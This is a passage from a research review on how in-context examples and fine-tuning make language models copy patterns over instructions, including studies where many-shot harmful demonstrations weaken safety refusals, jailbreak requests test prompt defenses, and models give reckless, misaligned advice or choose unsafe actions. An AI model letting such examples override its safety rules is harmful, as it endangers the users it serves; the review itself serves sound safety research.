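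In *Overthinking the Truth*, an early study of how models copy wrong answers, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models correct or incorrect examples and read off a provisional answer at each layer. The two kinds of example led to similar answers in the early layers. After a certain layer the answers diverged, and accuracy with incorrect examples kept falling. Halawi and colleagues identified attention heads in the late layers that attend to false answers in the examples and copy them. Disabling these heads reduced the loss of accuracy.

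So the early layers had often reached a better answer than the model's final one. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar two-step process in off-by-one addition, where the answer to every sum is one too high. Models first work out the ordinary sum, then apply the change they picked up from the examples. The second step cannot be simple copying, because each sum has a different answer.

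*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces the process in more detail in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A typical prompt contains twelve sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. Attention heads in the middle layers store the type of each sentence at its label. When the model reaches a new sentence, about 90 "reader" heads match its type to the stored ones and copy the label. They work like induction heads, except that they match meanings instead of identical tokens. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label.

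The table shows the factors by which the odds of the correct label changed in Qwen3-4B when Gao and Gao disabled some of these heads. The figures are converted from the published averages.

| Disabled heads | Factor | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| 24 brakes | 4.0 | 1.25 |

The brakes show that some parts of a network can restrain copying while others perform it. Without them, the model tends to prefer whichever label came last. Copying also depends on repetition. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per label and 96% of the time with six. Repetition does not explain why four of Camassa and Shiller's models followed a single contradictory reply at least half the time, but those models were larger and had been further trained for conversation.

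Gao and Gao also used the words "animal" and "food" as labels and then swapped them, as in the swapped-label experiments of *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2023. This splits the model's preference into two parts, both in natural logarithms of the odds:

pull of the examples = (normal labels + swapped labels) / 2

pull of the words' meaning = (normal labels − swapped labels) / 2

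In Qwen, the preference for the correct label was 5.4 with normal labels. The examples accounted for 2.86 of this, and the meaning of the words for the other 2.54. With swapped labels, the two effects oppose each other and nearly cancel (2.86 − 2.54 = 0.32), so the model favours the label that fits the examples by only about 58% to 42%. Large models in the older experiments followed swapped labels much more readily.

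The influence of meaning came mostly from outside the circuit that processes the examples. An instruction might likewise add a separate influence that the examples have to outweigh, but Gao and Gao did not study instructions.

### Examples as evidence

Adding up opposing forces in log odds is also how a statistician would weigh evidence. Suppose that a model starts with odds of 1000 to 1 that the user wants "USA" and not "EU". Suppose also that each turn in which the assistant says "EU" and the user carries on is five times likelier if the user wants "EU". By Bayes' rule, each such turn divides the odds by five:

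odds for the instruction after *N* turns = 1000 / 5ᴺ.

The odds fall to 200, 40, 8 and then 1.6 over the first four turns, still slightly favoring the instruction. The fifth turn lowers them to 0.32, which cuts the probability that the user wants "USA" from 62% to 24%. A model that always acts on the more likely reading would switch completely at the fifth turn, even though that turn was no stronger evidence than the others. An abrupt switch therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped weighing evidence.

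Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a formula in which evidence accumulates more slowly as examples mount:

log odds for the pattern = *a* · *m* + *b* + γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ.

Here *b* is the model's starting preference, which is negative if it leans against the pattern, and γ is the strength of the examples. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly additional examples lose their effect. The term *a* · *m* represents steering, in which researchers push the network's internal activity in a chosen direction with strength *m*. This term is zero without steering.

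The exponent comes from earlier findings about prediction. As a model sees more examples of a pattern, its remaining error on the *n*th example shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*⁻ᵅ. Bigelow and colleagues take the evidence from each example to shrink at the same rate, and adding it up over *N* examples gives a total proportional to *N*¹⁻ᵅ. The pattern draws level when the log odds reach zero, which without steering happens at

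*N*\* = (−*b* / γ)^(1/(1−α)).

In the worked example, *b* is −ln 1000 and γ is ln 5. If α is 0, every turn counts in full and the odds are even at 4.3 turns. If α is 0.5, *N* turns count as only √*N* turns, and the odds are even at 18.4 turns.

| Contradictory turns | Odds for the instruction, α = 0 | Odds for the instruction, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 27 |
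| 16 | practically 0 | 1.6 |
| 25 | practically 0 | 0.32 |

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath, then asked whether a statement was something it would say. Across five personas, the predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit the formula. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona took over, and 0.96 for the probabilities in a test with swapped labels. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B equally well, but that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

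This supports inference less strongly than the correlations suggest. The data left out of the main tests differed in the strength of steering, not in the number of examples, so they do not show that the formula can predict behaviour in longer prompts. A copying mechanism could produce the same S-shaped curve if each repetition made it a little stronger. Gao and Gao found that a reader head's total attention to matching labels hardly grew in longer prompts, which might explain the slowdown without any reasoning about evidence. One head put 18% of its attention on six matching labels and 19% on nine.

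The persona experiments had no written instruction for the examples to contradict. The starting preference *b* came from the model's training. An instruction might work like steering, which moved the curve left or right, so that a firmer instruction would just take more examples to overcome. Researchers could test this by varying an instruction's wording and checking whether γ and α stay the same.

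Training probably determines how much weight a model initially gives an instruction. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 examples that fitted two rules equally well. All the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones about restaurants, so the labels could stand for either opinion or topic. GPT-3 labelled new reviews by opinion 92% of the time. With an instruction to classify by topic, it did so 99% of the time.

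Here the examples left the choice open, so the instruction did not have to override them, but instructions still did not always work. In a wider comparison, telling a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to use the less usual rule made it do so 24 percentage points more often, while the version without that training did so 2 points less often. The trained version also kept sorting reviews by opinion when Si and colleagues told it to sort them by features such as punctuation.

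### A sentence that undoes a definition

Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment with redefined words comes closer to separating the two explanations, because it varies how a sentence relates to an instruction. After being instructed to read "letter" as "mouse", the model prefers "letter" as the word for what the cat chased. The table gives simplified examples of four kinds of intervening sentence and shows how each affects that preference.

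| Relation to the instruction | Sentence in between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing: uses "letter" for a mouse | The letter eats crumbs | "Letter" stays ahead |
| Contradicting: uses "mouse" for a letter | She mailed the mouse | "Mouse" moves ahead |
| Competing: a mouse is still a "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | "Mouse" moves ahead |
| Compatible: a letter is still a "letter" | She mailed the letter | "Letter" becomes less likely, but "mouse" does not overtake it |

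Without the instruction, one of these sentences raised the probability of the usual word by only about 5 percentage points. If the model were just repeating words it had seen, the sentences should have had a similar effect with and without the instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model interprets the instruction and the sentence in relation to each other. They compare this to hearing someone say "Put the kettle on" and then ask whether there is any orange juice left. The listener understands that the speaker's wishes have changed, although the speaker never withdrew the request.

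Mechanical repetition remains a serious alternative explanation. In all four cases, the model ended up preferring the word that had just appeared, and Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of priming. Only the compatible case is clear evidence against it, because "letter" stayed ahead but became less likely after a sentence that contained it. The weak effect without an instruction may also be misleading. "Mouse" was already far ahead of "letter" in that condition, so a sentence that favoured "mouse" had no preference to reverse.

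The results weakly favour inference over priming, and they come from a single model. A sentence such as "The word 'mouse' has one syllable" would be a useful addition, because it repeats the word without showing what it refers to. If that also brought "mouse" back, priming would be the better explanation.

### What a reasoning model writes before it switches

A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. Camassa and Shiller published three reasoning traces from Hermes-4 70B, and in all three the model ultimately fails to follow the instruction.

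In one case, the user asks the model to translate every question into Russian, but 43 prepared replies are in French. The model's reasoning goes back and forth over the conflict before concluding that the user "might have intended French, and the initial instruction was a mistake", and the model translates the question into French. This resembles the worked sum above, in which enough contrary turns outweigh a clear instruction.

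In another trace, an instruction to answer "USA" is followed by eight replies of "EU". The model recognises the replies as errors and writes, "From now on, every answer should be 'USA'," but then answers "EU". If its conclusion about what the user wanted had determined its answer, it would have answered "USA". A copying mechanism that acts when the model starts its reply would explain the result better.

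The remaining trace fits neither explanation neatly. The user wants "I hate being helpful", but eight replies read "I love being helpful". The model speculates that its programming prevents it from making negative statements, and repeats the friendly reply. It treats the replies as evidence about its own abilities rather than the user's wishes.

Camassa and Shiller chose these traces as illustrations, so the traces show that each kind of failure occurs but not how often. A written trace also isn't a reliable record of what caused an answer. The model could have been going to copy the French replies regardless, and written the reasoning to justify that. It would help to sort all the failures by whether the reasoning concludes in favour of the instruction or the pattern. Many failures like the "EU" one would be strong evidence for copying.

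### When switching is a fair reading

The worked calculation assumed that each contradictory turn is five times as likely if the user wants the pattern. That is a strong assumption when the assistant wrote the replies, because the only evidence is that the user saw "EU" and asked the next question without objecting.

Suppose a user who wants "EU" never objects. A user who wants "USA" would have to object to four out of five wrong replies for silence to be five times as likely from the user who wants "EU". If the user who wants "USA" would object to one in ten, each silent turn divides the odds by only 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, and the pattern doesn't outweigh the instruction until the 66th turn.

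The turns are also not independent, because a user who doesn't read the replies will be silent every time, as will a program that sends its questions automatically. If there is a 1% chance that someone who wants "USA" is silent for such a reason, even endless silence is at most 100 times more likely from a user who wants "EU". If the odds start at 1000 to 1 in favor of the instruction, they can never fall below 10 to 1. A model that reasoned this way would say "USA" no matter how long the conversation became. The models that stopped following the instruction after one or two replies either started with far less confidence in it or were not weighing the evidence well.

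Camassa and Shiller told models that the replies were prepared in advance, which should remove this evidence altogether. Most of the models then obeyed the instruction more often, which is consistent with inference. But inference doesn't explain why some still copied the pattern in most trials.

Examples that the user typed are better evidence. Someone who asks for answers in Russian and then supplies three model answers in French has probably made a mistake in either the instruction or the examples, so a clarifying question would be reasonable. When to drop a rule also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly dropping a rule is 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the model should drop the rule only when the odds for the pattern exceed 100 to 1. With the original figures, that takes eight turns instead of five.

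Formerly valid examples can't show that the user has dropped a constraint, because they come before it. In the sorting task, the three solutions that call `sorted` precede the ban, so a model that weighs evidence correctly should ignore them when deciding whether the ban applies. An induction head could still copy them, so such examples are the better test of the two explanations. The single outdated reply in the IHEval experiments did almost no harm, as the inference explanation would predict, but it also gave a copying mechanism very little to repeat. A proper test would need a long run of formerly valid examples before the new rule.

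## Examples that weaken safety behaviour

A rule to answer "USA" or to avoid `sorted` exists only in the conversation where a user states it. A model's refusal to help with a dangerous request comes mostly from training, so the model can refuse even when nobody mentions safety. Developers may also state a rule against helping in the prompt. Examples can therefore conflict with a trained rule, a stated rule or both.

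### Trained and stated rules

*Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes safety training as a change in a model's parameters. The trained model *M* computes its answer as

*y* = *M*(*x*; θ′),

where *x* is the input and θ′ the parameters after training, which make the model more likely to refuse unsafe requests. A stated rule leaves the parameters alone and becomes part of *x*, along with the examples.

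A trained rule thus has no position in the conversation, so adding examples cannot move it further from the last question. This removes one of the main uncertainties in Camassa and Shiller's test. But a trained rule also has no fixed wording, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour or ask the model to state it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked models for their policies on 45 categories of harm, including when they refuse and whether a fictional setting makes a difference.

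Developers intend some trained rules to be firmer than others. OpenAI has a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults. In the April version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) also allowed context to override the weakest rules without an explicit instruction. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Anthropic reserves "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours and otherwise relies more on the model's judgement.

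Examples can legitimately change how a model applies a weak default. A model that stops answering "USA" after many replies of "EU", for instance, may have made a fair guess about what the user wants. But examples cannot lift a hard rule, whatever the user wants, because the user who supplies them has no authority to lift it.

### Harmless and harmful examples

Earlier research showed that long series of examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests can make a model less likely to refuse them. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, asked what models learn from such examples. Models might learn that the assistant always does what the user asks, or only that it answers harmful requests.

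To find out, they mixed two kinds of example. Harmful examples pair a harmful request with a helpful answer. They are contradictory examples, although the rule they break is not stated in the input. Harmless examples pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer. They resemble formerly valid examples, because giving users what they asked for was right in each of them but is wrong for the harmful request that follows.

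Dai and Patel tested three hypotheses about how likely a model is to comply with that last request, given *B* harmless examples and *H* harmful ones.

| Hypothesis | Probability depends on | Effect of adding harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | *B* + *H* | The same as adding harmful ones |
| Harmful count | *H* only | None |
| Joint count | *B* and *H* separately | An increase (amplification) or a decrease (dilution) |

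The last request came from a pool of 1,404 harmful requests, and each model received every request twice per condition, with different examples each time. Any reply that a classifier did not judge to be a refusal counted as compliance. This could include evasive or useless answers, so the compliance rate doesn't directly measure harm.

In the first experiment, Dai and Patel fixed the total number of examples at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. At every total, compliance changed with the harmful share, and generally rose as it increased, in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, so the total alone does not determine compliance. The experiment compares harmful examples with the same number of harmless ones, a control that Camassa and Shiller's design lacked.

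Differences in topic or length do not explain the result. One set of harmless examples was made by rewriting harmful requests, so that a request for instructions to build a bomb became one for instructions to build a PC. The three models' behaviour still changed with the share of harmful examples. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed small differences with ordinary harmless examples but no significant ones with the rewritten requests. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish the two kinds of example, but the evidence is solid for only three.

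The second experiment kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. Dai and Patel fitted the results, about 42,000 trials per model, with

log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ ln(*H* + 1) + β₂ ln(*B* + 1).

A β₂ of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution. The table's last column, calculated from β₂, shows the factor by which 32 harmless examples change the odds of complying.

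| Model | Complied without any examples | β₂ | *p* | Factor for 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | < .001 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | < .001 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | .11 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | .011 | 1.12 |

Harmless examples made Gemma and Llama considerably safer. A factor of 0.50 on the odds of compliance would lower a compliance rate of 50% to 33%. The examples had no clear effect on OLMo and raised GPT-OSS's compliance only slightly, equivalent to a rise from 10.3% to 11.4%. Agents can show a larger effect in the same direction as GPT-OSS. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that an agent's own correct decision made a later violation more likely in 13 models, mostly in tasks whose prompt did not state the rule.

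Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples remind Gemma and Llama of their role as a helpful and harmless assistant. When 16 of 64 examples were harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. This drop contradicts a simpler explanation, that the models respond to the proportion of harmful examples and harmless ones merely weaken the influence of the rest. If that were so, compliance would never fall below its level without examples. Either the harmless examples strengthened Llama's refusals, or long conversations of any kind make it refuse more.

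The rate rose to 7 points above its starting level when 32 of the 64 examples were harmful, and to 17 points above when 48 were. Gemma complied with 68.3% of requests in that second condition. Harmful examples therefore weaken a trained rule too, but it often lasts longer than a stated formatting rule. OLMo, which is in both studies, followed Camassa and Shiller's fixed-phrase instructions no more than half the time after two contradictory replies. The comparison is rough because refusing a harmful request and repeating a phrase are very different tasks.

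The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 of each kind, Gemma, Llama and OLMo refused more often when the conversation ended with harmless examples than when it ended with harmful ones. The difference between the best and worst order was 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS's refusal rate hardly changed. Putting the harmful examples at the beginning or in the middle gave nearly the same result, so only the most recent examples seem to have had extra influence.

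Recency does not explain why harmless examples made Gemma and Llama safer in the second experiment. The harmless examples came before the harmful ones, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the last request.

### Copying a format without complying

A model can copy the form of the examples and still follow its safety rule. Dai and Patel tested this with 64 examples whose answers all began with the same words, either a neutral "Answer:" or a cheerful offer to help. They measured how often the model's own reply began that way.

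Llama copied "Answer:" in 86% to 92% of its replies regardless of the share of harmful examples, while its compliance rate varied by more than 27 points. Among its refusals, 86.9% began with "Answer:". When the examples opened with the offer to help, 51.5% of its refusals did too, so Llama offered to help and then declined. In these cases, copying the repeated text did not determine whether Llama complied.

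Gemma began 52.1% of its compliant replies with the offer to help but only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel interpret this as evidence of a different refusal mechanism, in which the decision to refuse overrides everything the model has picked up from the examples. This evidence is limited because it covers only the first few words of each reply. A model that starts every refusal with its own stock phrase can't also start it with a copied one. Checking whether Gemma's refusals copy a closing line or a list format would be a better test.

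Llama copied the examples' openings far more often than Gemma did, but Gemma's safety behaviour changed more. Counting copied openings can therefore mislead researchers about how much the examples influenced each model.

### What preference training changed

Dai and Patel also compared OLMo at its three stages of training.

| Stage | β₂ | *p* | Factor for 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | < .001 | 1.38 |
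| After preference training | −0.011 | .13 | 0.96 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.012 | .11 | 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, each example of a helpful answer to an ordinary request made OLMo somewhat more likely to answer a harmful one. Its refusals apparently depended on how cooperative it was in general. Preference training removed this effect. The change is too large to be chance, since the two coefficients differ by about ten times the standard error implied by the published *p*-values. Reinforcement learning lowered the compliance rate further but did not change the influence of harmless examples.

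Preference training was also the stage that helped OLMo in Camassa and Shiller's test of stated rules. This might be because comparing good and bad answers teaches a model when to cooperate as well as how. Neither study tested this explanation, and both results come from the same family of models.

Preference training stopped harmless examples from weakening OLMo's refusals, but harmful examples still weakened them. Further training can also damage safety behaviour, even when the training data is harmless.

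### Narrow examples and broadly harmful answers

The harmful examples in Dai and Patel's study came before another harmful request. More surprisingly, examples of one kind of bad advice can change a model's answers to unrelated, innocent questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and first observed it after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues then reported that examples in a prompt can cause it too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that it grows when instructions prioritise the context.

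Liu and colleagues thought "context" was too vague a term, because a model may treat the same text as behaviour to continue or as information to consult. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports, presented either as an assistant's earlier answers to users or as quotations from documents. The model then answered one of 64 questions, 35 of which had nothing to do with money, physical risk, health or crime.

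Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how safe and well-intentioned it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten separate sets of eight answers.

| Subject of the examples | As an assistant's answers | As quoted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Money, all questions | 30.6% | 0.6% |
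| Money, unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Sports, all questions | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Sports, unrelated questions | 31.4% | 1.4% |

One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After examples, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. After documents with the same text, it recommended learning a few phrases of the language. People who judged 320 of the answers without knowing which condition each came from found a similar gap.

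The effect varied greatly between models. The table gives the rates after eight examples of reckless financial advice.

| Model | As an assistant's answers | As documents | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 1% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 1% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |

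The three models that gave no misaligned answers are clearly less susceptible than Gemini, but the test was too small to exclude a weaker effect. A model with a true rate of 11%, the same as Grok's, would still have about a 2% chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32 trials, and the trials reused 16 questions. Liu and colleagues also tested several open-weight models with up to 128 examples and found no consistent difference between examples and documents.

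*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave models a record of three unsafe past actions and a neutral prompt. Four flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe next action in 100 scenarios, while a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro chose unsafe actions in 76 of them. Rearranging the options lowered Gemini's rate to 47%, so part of the 76% reflects their order.

The effect in Gemini weakened with more than eight examples. The share of misaligned answers was about 40% with two, four or eight examples of financial advice, then fell to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. In Camassa and Shiller's test, by contrast, longer runs of contradictory replies generally made models less obedient. The difference may be that danger is easier to recognise in a long series of reckless answers than in repeated replies of "EU", which contain nothing alarming.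 However, Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples in this part of the study, so the decline could also be due to which examples they added.

The difference between examples and documents is relevant to the two explanations of copying. An induction head could respond differently to examples and documents, because only the examples contain the marker that opens a reply. But it could not turn sentences about money into reckless advice about loneliness. A function vector for giving reckless advice could do that, as could the model's inference about how this assistant is supposed to behave.

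Two further results favour inference. When the researchers labelled the same questions and answers as negative examples, none of Gemini's 128 answers was misaligned. People in Chrysikou and Weisberg's study, by contrast, still copied faulty parts of a design after learning of the faults. Grok's answers also depended on who appeared to have written the text. In conversations that encouraged it to continue the pattern, 35% of its answers were misaligned after financial advice in its own earlier replies, but only 1% after the same advice in a tool's output. The source made much less difference to Gemini, whose rates were 52% and 45%.

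### Safety rules written into the prompt

Few studies put a safety rule and the examples in the same prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, using small models of up to 8 billion parameters. The rule gave the model either the role of a "safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant" or the task of giving safe answers and refusing harmful requests. Some prompts also contained three examples, either of ordinary helpful answers or of refusals. The researchers then sent harmful requests designed to get past the model's safeguards.

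The stated rule made Qwen3-8B's answers safer on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. The share of safe answers rose from 75.6% without the rule to 98.8% with the role and 93.1% with the task. A trained rule and a stated one can therefore reinforce each other.

Wang and colleagues mainly claim that examples strengthen the role but weaken the task. The table shows how many percentage points the examples added to the share of safe answers. The AdvBench figures are averages over all five models, and the second set of figures covers four collections of requests.

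| Rule and examples | AdvBench | Four collections (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Role, helpful answers | +0.1 | −0.6 ± 3.1 |
| Role, refusals | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 5.4 |
| Task, helpful answers | −6.6 | −3.0 ± 7.6 |
| Task, refusals | −8.7 | −4.0 ± 5.4 |

The published averages for the role on AdvBench, +2.0 and +2.2, exclude a reasoning model that did much worse with examples, while the averages for the task include it. When both include all five models, the benefit for the role disappears. The loss for the task is larger, but it varies so much between models and collections that it may not be a general effect.

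Wang and colleagues' explanation, that examples draw attention away from the task, is also weak. Their formula for this effect depends only on the length of the instruction and the examples, so it should apply to the role as well. None of their examples broke the safety rule, so the study cannot show whether a model would still follow a stated rule after seeing harmful examples.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing that. They gave Gemini user messages that contained harmful answers and pressed it to continue in the same way. In half of the trials, a system message told the model to treat this material as untrusted evidence.

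| Type of user message | Subject | Misaligned without the system message | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Money | 53.3% | 0% |
| Direct request | Sports | 49.5% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | Money | 40.0% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | Sports | 56.2% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 105 answers, so the true rate with the system message could still be as high as 3.5%. The system message had a much stronger effect than Camassa and Shiller obtained by telling models that the earlier replies were prepared. But the written instruction in Liu and colleagues' experiment agreed with the model's safety training, while the "USA" instruction had no such support. The system message also ranked above the user's message, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that rank from the effect of calling the material untrusted.

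## Fine-tuning examples and the loss of instruction following

A system message can instruct a model not to rely on the examples in its input, but it can't single out fine-tuning examples in the same way, because they remain only as a change in the model's weights.

### How training on answers builds a habit

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt *x* and a demonstrated answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual loss, the quantity that training reduces:

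loss = −Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the next demonstrated token, based on the prompt and the answer so far. Training works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to every possible first token.
2. The training software takes the negative logarithm of the demonstrated token's probability. If the model gave `sorted` a probability of 60%, the loss for that token is 0.51.
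3. The software adds the demonstrated token to the input, whatever the model would have written, and moves on to the next one.
4. After the last token, it adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total loss. `sorted` might now have a probability of 70% and a loss of 0.36.

Because probabilities add up to 1, a handwritten loop becomes less likely, even though no example showed that it was wrong.

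The loss depends on the prompt, so a model can learn to answer differently when a rule is present, but only if the examples show that the rule makes a difference. A simplified model of the sorting task shows why:

log odds of calling `sorted` = *b* + *w* · *r*.

The value of *r* is 1 if the prompt bans `sorted` and 0 if it does not. The number *b* is the strength of the habit, and *w* is the effect of the ban. Let *d* be 1 if the demonstrated answer calls `sorted` and 0 if it uses a loop, and let *p* be the model's current probability of calling `sorted`. A training step of size η changes the two numbers by

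Δ*b* = η(*d* − *p*) and Δ*w* = η(*d* − *p*) · *r*.

| Training examples | Habit (*b*) | Effect of the ban (*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, answers call `sorted` | Grows | No change |
| Ban in every prompt, answers call `sorted` | Grows | Weakens |
| Ban in every prompt, answers use loops | Shrinks | Strengthens equally |
| Ban in half the prompts, answers obey it | Stays high | Strengthens |

The top row is the training equivalent of formerly valid examples, and the second row of contradictory ones. In the third row, the ban never varies, so the examples don't show whether the loops are there because of the ban or because programmers always write loops. Only the examples in the last row distinguish between these two explanations. A model trained on the third row will tend to write loops for users who never asked for them.

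### Habit and forgetting

Suppose that *b* is 2 and *w* is −6 before training. The model calls `sorted` 88% of the time without the ban and 2% with it. If training without any bans raises *b* to 7 and leaves *w* unchanged, the model will call `sorted` 73% of the time despite the ban because it has learned a habit. If training instead leaves *b* at 2 but weakens *w* to −1, the violation rate is also 73%, but the cause is forgetting, in the sense that the rule has lost most of its influence.

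Researchers can use an unrelated rule to test whether a fine-tuned model has only learned a habit or has lost its general ability to follow instructions. They ask the model to follow a constraint that does not conflict with the trained method, such as answering in lower case, and compare it with a copy trained on neutral examples. A model that has only learned a habit will still follow the constraint, but one that has lost the general ability will break it too. Networks use the same weights for many rules, so one round of training can cause both problems.

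### Instructions that go against training

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that existing models had acquired. They listed conventions that people follow when writing answers for fine-tuning, such as correct facts and a readable layout, then wrote instructions that require the opposite. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Other models graded the answers, with 98% accuracy against human experts' scores.

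The table gives English scores out of 100 for five models on four of the eight types. In the last type, the question is faulty and the model should correct it.

| Model | All eight types | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers | Faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 76 | 83 | 68 | 79 | 57 |
| GPT-5-high | 74 | 84 | 73 | 75 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 | 85 | 72 | 33 | 66 |
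| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 54 | 80 | 58 | 58 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40 | 85 | 22 | 22 | 35 |

All five models could usually leave out comments, so going against a convention is not always difficult. Qwen3-235B Instruct, which does not use extended reasoning, did well at leaving out comments but poorly at unusual formatting. It ranked fifth on IFEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, but at least eight places lower on this one.

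Zhang and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning helps models override their habits. The overall scores support this, but on faulty questions the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B did far worse than the Instruct version in both languages. Extended reasoning also often led models back to the usual answers on altered puzzles.

The benchmark is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures. The researchers did not vary any model's training, and they attribute the failures to fine-tuning because the instructions contradict the conventions it teaches. A model that refuses to give a wrong answer may be following a trained rule about honesty rather than a formatting habit.

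*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* adds a check on whether the model can do the underlying task. It tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 on multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and arithmetic. The conflicting instruction was to choose a wrong option, give the opposite label or return twice the answer. The measure is

failure rate = P(usual answer despite the conflicting instruction | correct under the usual instruction).

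| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions | Science questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 80% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 92% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 36% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 1% | 9% | 18% |

The smallest models nearly always gave the usual answer to the reading questions, while the largest almost never did. The results in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. Random guessing would give the usual answer to 25% of four-option questions and 50% of two-label ones, so the 9-billion-parameter model's failures on the reading questions and reviews could be guesses. The arithmetic figures for the two smallest models come from only about 16 and 11 problems per wording, because those models solved so few.

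The failure rate also depended heavily on the instruction's wording. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three wordings of the same instruction.

The failure rate excludes models that cannot do the usual task but still includes models that cannot do the altered one. To choose a wrong option, a model has to work out the right one and avoid it before it writes its first token. Small models may be unable to do this without writing out their reasoning. A control could ask for an equally complicated step that doesn't conflict with any habit.

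### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained a habit into three sizes of OLMo-2 by fine-tuning them on 21,606 short factual examples. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, always appeared in the same grammatical pattern. The researchers then varied the words and the pattern separately. The table gives the share of correct answers.

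| Test prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern, same words | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Usual pattern, opposite meaning | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Usual pattern, random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning in a new pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern of another kind of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning barely changed accuracy, but using the grammatical pattern of another kind of fact cut it by 41 to 54 points. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a false association between grammar and subject, which can override meaning.

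"False" is too strong. The researchers deliberately worded every pattern neutrally, to indicate only that two things were connected, so the pattern was the main clue in the training data to which fact about a person or place was the right answer. A model that answers with a genre when it sees the genre pattern has learned correctly from that data. Still, the models came to rely on the pattern and largely ignored the words, which shows the danger of training data in which one feature never varies.

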